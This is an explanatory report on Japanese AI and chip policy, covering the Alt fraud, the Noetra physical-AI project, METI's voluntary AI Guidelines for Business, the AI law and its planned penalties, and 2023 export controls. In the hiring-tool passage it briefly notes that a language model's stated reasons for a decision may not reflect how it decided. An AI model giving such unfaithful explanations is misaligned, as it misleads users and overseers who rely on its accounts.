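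A Tokyo court convicted two former executives of the AI developer Alt in May 2026 and fined the company 300 million yen. The court found about 11 billion yen of fictitious sales, and the judge said Alt had obtained a stock market listing "that should not have been approved", according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Execs of AI Developer Alt Found Guilty over Window-Dressing* (2026).

The fraud is the most likely reason for Alt's absence in June 2025, but METI's account doesn't give a reason. It is also unclear how much of its subsidy Alt received or whether it had to repay any. Alt deceived the stock exchange as well as METI. Still, METI should check whether the companies it pays to rent computers have real customers.

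### Noetra

On 30 June 2026 METI said it would give 387.3 billion yen to a project led by Noetra, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* (2026). This is the fiscal 2026 budget's allocation for physical AI, and about forty times what METI budgeted for GENIAC's first cycle. The project could receive 1 trillion yen over five years.

SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda each took a stake of more than 10% in Noetra, according to Nation Thailand's *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture*. Altogether 44 companies and organisations have invested, including the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, came from SoftBank and calls the company a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*). Many of its engineers are on loan from investors and from AIST,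 which also handles the project's more exploratory research.

Noetra plans to develop its multimodal model in three stages, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026), a joint release of 17 July. From fiscal 2026 it aims to build a model that reasons and follows instructions well in Japanese. By fiscal 2028 the model should also handle images, video and audio together with text. Its goal for fiscal 2030 is what it calls "Real-world Native AI", which would understand physical space and properties and work in real surroundings.

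For this, Noetra plans to install about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors in a data centre of roughly 140 megawatts (*Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots*, 2026). A developer in GENIAC's second cycle could get at most 800 processors through METI's block booking, so Noetra would have about 34 times as many. The gap in total computing power would be much larger, because a Rubin processor is two generations newer than an H100 and far more powerful, and Noetra would keep its machines for longer than six months.

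The timetable looks tight. Construction of the computing facility is due to start in April 2027 and operation in June 2028. Noetra would then have at most ten months to use it before the second-stage model is due at the end of fiscal 2028. Until the facility opens, Noetra will rely on computers run by other Japanese providers. Rubin will also be about two years old by then, and probably no longer Nvidia's best chip.

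Later funding depends on progress. Under NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, outside experts will test Noetra's released model every year, compare it with developments elsewhere and advise on whether to change the targets or stop. This is a better safeguard than GENIAC's short subsidies had. But nearly two-fifths of the trillion yen falls in the first year, before there is much to test. The targets for March 2029 and March 2031 also describe abilities without setting scores. NEDO explains that there is no agreed way yet to measure such models. That is a fair reason, but the lack of scores will make failure harder to establish.

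### Does Japan need its own model?

NEDO's best argument is that robots will have to learn from data on how Japanese companies make things, and those companies may not want to give that data to a foreign AI provider. NEDO also fears that Japan could lose access to foreign models, or have to accept whatever their makers decide about price and energy use. By July 2026, fears of foreign curbs on software had led Japan to offer its own technology to partners such as India and Malaysia, according to South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026).

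The government plans to write this concern into its national security policy. An outline presented to the LDP on 25 November 2026 calls for less reliance on other countries' AI and heavy investment in automated driving and physical AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). It also aims for Japan to become the leading AI nation after the United States and China. METI was more ambitious when it discussed Noetra in June, hoping to catch up with both countries in AI for robots.

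Third place may be achievable, but it would not by itself give companies a reason to use a Japanese model. A manufacturer choosing software for its robots will compare Noetra's model with the best one it can buy from any country. A trillion yen, or about $6 billion, is a large sum for METI but very little compared with what the leading American companies spend. NEDO justifies paying the full cost by arguing that no Japanese company could afford enough processors alone. If so, it is hard to see how Noetra will keep up after the public money ends in fiscal 2030.

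The project also depends on Nvidia's processors. IDC's *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (2026) titles its analysis of the project "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence". NEDO's plan warns that foreign governments can apply their trade controls beyond their borders, which applies at least as much to American processors as to American models. A foreign company can cut off access to an online model overnight, whereas processors keep working once Noetra has them. But Noetra would need new ones every few years, and Rapidus, the obvious domestic manufacturer, has just postponed its own AI chips.

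A cheaper option would be to keep adapting open models, as Rakuten did. Once a company has downloaded an open model, nobody can take it away, and the company can train it further on its own data without sending that data abroad. NEDO's objection is that Japanese developers would still depend on foreigners for the next version. This seems right, and the dependence matters more if the best open models are Chinese. But it is a reason to have a fallback, which need not match the world's best models or cost a trillion yen.

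Noetra has one advantage over earlier efforts, because its investors include many of the manufacturers that would use its model and hold the data to train it. According to NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, it has also agreed to release the trained model within Japan during the project. GENIAC's developers could then build their specialised models on it.

Sakana AI, which took part in GENIAC's first and fourth cycles and has invested in Noetra, said it would start developing its own foundation model, Sawara, in November 2026. Its stated aims, to strengthen Japanese manufacturing and reduce reliance on foreign technology in defence and cybersecurity, are much the same as the government's, according to *Japans drag mot USA och Kina* (Stenlund, 2026).

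## What rules have the ministers set for AI and for chip exports?

METI's guidance on AI is voluntary, but its export rules require companies to get a licence before shipping listed chip-making machines abroad. The two differ mostly because the export law already let the minister add machines to the list, whereas Japan's AI law contains no penalties. The Cabinet Office is now drafting penalties that would apply only to the most capable AI systems.

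### One set of guidelines instead of three

METI and the communications ministry (MIC) issued the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April 2024, when Saito was minister, but the work had begun under Nishimura. In May 2023, the government's AI Strategy Council called for a review of existing guidance because generative AI was spreading, according to METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024). The two ministries merged three existing documents (MIC's 2017 guidelines on AI research, its 2019 guidelines on AI use, and METI's 2022 guidelines on AI governance), using METI's for the structure. The draft drew 3,947 public comments, according to MIC's *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the "(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business"* (2024).

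The ministries divide companies into developers (who build AI systems), providers (who turn them into products and services) and business users. One company can have several roles. Ten principles apply to all three groups. Companies should work on seven themselves: putting people first, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. They should work with the rest of society on the other three: education, fair competition and innovation. How much a company does should depend on the risk and on its resources, according to MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026).

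The ministries expect more from companies that develop the most advanced systems, including the newest foundation models. These expectations come from the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. Developers should look for risks before and after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. Where technically feasible, they should also help people recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks. Since February 2025 developers have been able to report on their compliance through an international framework, but this reporting is also voluntary.

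The government considered ways to encourage companies to follow the guidelines. According to a press report on the draft, reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, one option was a certificate for companies that follow best practice. Officials also considered requiring bidders for government contracts to comply.

### A company that hires with AI

More and more large Japanese companies use AI to interview graduates, according to News On Japan's *AI Replaces Human Interviewers in Japan's Graduate Recruitment Drive* (2026). They hope to make evaluations fairer and save recruiters' time. If a manufacturer buys an interview tool from a software company that built it on another company's model, the current guidelines set different tasks for each of the three companies.

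| Role | Company in this example | What the ministries ask of it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Use representative data, check for bias and document how it built the model |
| Provider | The software company | Check the tool's results regularly for bias and explain its proper use and risks |
| Business user | The manufacturer | Use the tool as intended, tell applicants about it, have people make a reasonable judgement and offer a help desk |

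If the manufacturer fine-tuned the model on records of its past hires, it would also take on the developer's tasks. The ministries clarified this in the 2026 revision, which they describe in *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026).

They also warned that when a language model gives reasons for a decision, it is producing a plausible explanation, which may not reflect how it made the decision. A manufacturer that asks a hiring tool why it marked an applicant down therefore can't simply pass on the answer as the reason.

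This advice is sensible, but it leaves much to the manufacturer's discretion. A recruiter who spends ten seconds confirming the tool's score might call that a reasonable human judgement. If the manufacturer skips the human check, the guidelines neither let the ministries fine it nor give a rejected applicant a right of appeal. Other laws still apply, including the law on personal information.

### Revisions and adoption

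The guidelines are not law, so the ministries can revise them without a vote in the Diet, and they have done so three times. Version 1.01 came out in November 2024 and version 1.1 in March 2025, both while Muto was minister, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). Version 1.2, the current one, came out under Akazawa on 31 March 2026.

The latest revision added AI agents, which act on their own to reach a goal, and physical AI, which METI is also paying Noetra to develop. An agent connected to a company's databases could accidentally leak internal data. The ministries therefore advise companies to give agents as few permissions as possible, review their actions, and keep a person involved where mistakes could cause serious harm. They mentioned systems they call "agentic AI" only briefly, leaving most of the subject for a later revision.

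It is hard to give the ministers much personal credit for these changes. METI's AI industry office drafts the revisions with MIC and outside experts, and both ministries hired the consultancy PwC to help, according to MIC's *令和７年度の活動について* (2026).

The best public evidence of adoption is a set of company case studies in the appendix. NEC, Toshiba, Fujitsu, SoftBank and NTT Data describe how they assess AI risks and organise oversight, and the 2026 revision added IBM and Amazon Web Services. These examples show that large technology companies can put the guidelines into practice. But these companies have compliance departments and a commercial interest in looking responsible, so their examples are weak evidence about small manufacturers.

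The ministries' advisers worried that the guidelines were getting too long for small companies and local governments. METI responded with a beginner's guide, and MIC with a chatbot that helps readers find the relevant passages. These may help, but the chatbot is of little use to companies that have no reason to read the guidelines.

Another revision is under way. Since August 2026, a working group at IPA, the METI agency that also holds the state's Rapidus shares, has been reviewing the guidelines' section on risks. It published a summary of its third meeting on 17 November but kept the secretariat's papers from all three meetings private, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). Withholding the papers is disappointing because the ministries say they write the guidelines together with companies, researchers and consumers.

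### The case for voluntary rules

In December 2024, a government panel warned that too much regulation could hold back innovation and said the law should be used only where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily, according to Jiji Press. Another reason for restraint is that AI changes quickly. The ministries added advice on AI agents about a year after the previous version of their guidance, which would have been difficult with a statute.

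The same panel wanted a law that would let the government ask companies for information, and Ishiba told ministers to prepare a bill. The Diet passed it on 28 May 2025, when Muto was METI minister, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The law created an AI strategy headquarters that the prime minister leads and all ministers belong to, according to the Cabinet Office. It also lets the government investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and then give companies guidance and advice.

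Companies have few duties under the law. According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), only Article 7 of the law's 28 articles is really addressed to them, and it requires them to cooperate with government policy. The firm still warns companies not to assume they can do nothing, because the guidelines fill in what the law leaves open, though careless companies may ignore this good advice.

A Cabinet Office working group disclosed in November 2026 that the government had carried out investigations under the law and that some businesses had not cooperated, according to 日本時事新聞. The group did not name them. Under the panel's 2024 test, this lack of cooperation justifies a legal obligation.

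### Penalties for advanced AI

The working group first met on 28 October 2026. On 27 November, the government's AI strategy panel presented an outline of a bill that would give the state more authority, introduce penalties and require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet.

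Under the working group's draft of 18 November, providers would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, recommend measures and issue orders. It could impose a penalty only if a provider defied a demand, not simply because the provider's safety measures were poor.

The draft covers AI that could play a central part in a cyberattack or in terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. It also covers foreign services with a certain amount of use in Japan. The group had not yet decided how capable a model must be for the draft to cover it. The group was also reluctant to impose the same duties on companies that only build someone else's model into their products.

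The manufacturer with the interview tool would therefore see no change. The group rejected a general law on AI risks and left matters such as discrimination to existing laws and guidelines. For most companies that use AI, the voluntary guidelines will remain the main rules even if the bill passes.

The proposed fines are small for the companies most likely to face them. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for defying an order, and up to a year in prison for individuals. In the European Union, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. Japan's fine would matter very little to OpenAI, but the company's managers in Japan would probably take the threat of prison seriously. Inspectors could also visit companies with inadequate safety measures.

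The working group heard from six companies on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese arm said that voluntary efforts were "insufficient" and supported binding rules for the developers of the most advanced models, including a risk report every six months. Google warned against rigid rules and opposed any obligations that would apply before a model's release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that foreign competitors would escape the rules, leaving the burden on companies in Japan. The draft addresses that concern, but enforcing an order against a provider with no office in Japan would be difficult.

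While preparing these duties, the government is looking for rules to relax. In November 2026 its regulatory reform council began discussing which regulations hold back AI and self-driving vehicles, and aims to make recommendations around May 2027, according to News On Japan.

### METI's part in the AI law

The Cabinet Office leads on the AI law, so neither Muto nor Akazawa is mainly responsible for it. Kimi Onoda was the minister for AI strategy in November 2025, and Toshiharu Furukawa has had that job since September 2026. Akazawa takes part as a member of the strategy headquarters, like every other minister.

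METI's most direct role is through the AI Safety Institute, housed at IPA. The institute evaluates the safety of AI models and publishes guides to doing so, including one on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Under the working group's draft, the law would expand the institute's role, but the group did not say by how much.

This could matter more than the size of the fines. The government can't tell a provider which safety measures are missing unless it has people who understand the model. If the institute does that work, METI's agency will supply much of the expertise behind a law that another part of the government administers. METI also pays Japanese companies to develop AI through GENIAC and Noetra, which is a good reason to protect the institute's independence.

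### Licences for chip-making equipment

METI has binding powers over exports that the government lacks over AI, and Nishimura used them in 2023. In October 2022, the United States had restricted exports to China of chip-making equipment and technology with possible military uses. It then asked Japan and the Netherlands, which also have major equipment makers, to take similar steps, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023).

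On 31 March 2023 Nishimura announced that Japan would control exports of 23 more types of chipmaking equipment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Export Control for advanced semiconductor-manufacturing equipment*. METI took comments on the draft ordinance until 29 April and issued the final version, which still covered 23 items, on 23 May. The ordinance took effect on 23 July, less than four months after the announcement. The non-binding AI guidelines took almost eleven months from the council's call for a review.

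The 23 items include machines that clean silicon wafers, coat them with thin films, heat them, print circuit patterns on them, etch them and inspect them. A machine needs a licence only if it uses a specified technology or performs above a specified threshold, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank that translated the rules. METI aimed to control equipment for the most advanced chips, so factories that make older types can still buy many Japanese machines without a licence under these rules.

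A Japanese company that wants to export an etching machine first compares the machine's specifications with METI's list. If the machine is listed, the company needs a licence wherever the buyer is, as Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* explains. The company can use a simplified procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but for China it has to apply to METI for individual permission. The controls also cover related technology, including know-how sent without the machine.

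Nishimura said that METI did not have specific countries in mind, according to DigiTimes. The ordinance names none, but the simplified procedure means that it affects some countries much more than others. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, where the leading chipmakers have their factories, qualify for the procedure, and China is the only large market for advanced equipment that doesn't.

### How closely did Japan follow Washington?

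Japan closely followed the aim of the American rules. Nishimura announced Japan's rules less than six months after the American ones, at Washington's request, and after talks among Japan, the United States and the Netherlands about further restricting exports to China, as Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) points out. METI probably wouldn't have chosen the same moment by itself.

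Nishimura had more say over the form of the controls. He chose a list of machines that applies to every destination, whereas the American restrictions openly targeted China. This let Japan tighten its controls without publicly singling out China.

The licence requirement also gives METI discretion to approve a sale to one Chinese factory and refuse a sale to another. The amount of trade the 2023 rules stopped depends on these decisions, so the length of the list is a poor guide to it. A later minister could become stricter or more lenient towards China without amending the ordinance.

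### China's restrictions on Japan

Under Akazawa, Japan has itself faced export controls. In January 2026 China restricted exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to 20 Japanese companies and organisations. On 29 June it added another 20, according to News On Japan's *Japan Politics Daily* (2026). The goods include rare earths, metals that Japanese manufacturers need for civilian and defence products.

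The immediate cause of China's restrictions was a remark Takaichi made in the Diet in November 2025 about a possible conflict over Taiwan. The chip controls may have added to China's grievances, but the timing suggests the restrictions were not revenge for them, since Nishimura's rules had been in force for about two and a half years when China drew up its first list.

If Japan tightens its own export controls further, China could restrict materials that Japanese factories depend on, and METI can't fix such a shortage by issuing licenses. A future minister will have to consider that risk if Washington makes another request.

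Minoru Kihara, the government's chief spokesman, protested in June that China's measures targeted only Japan and departed from international practice. Japan can make that complaint more easily because its own 2023 rules name no country, but China is unlikely to be persuaded, since those rules were aimed at it.
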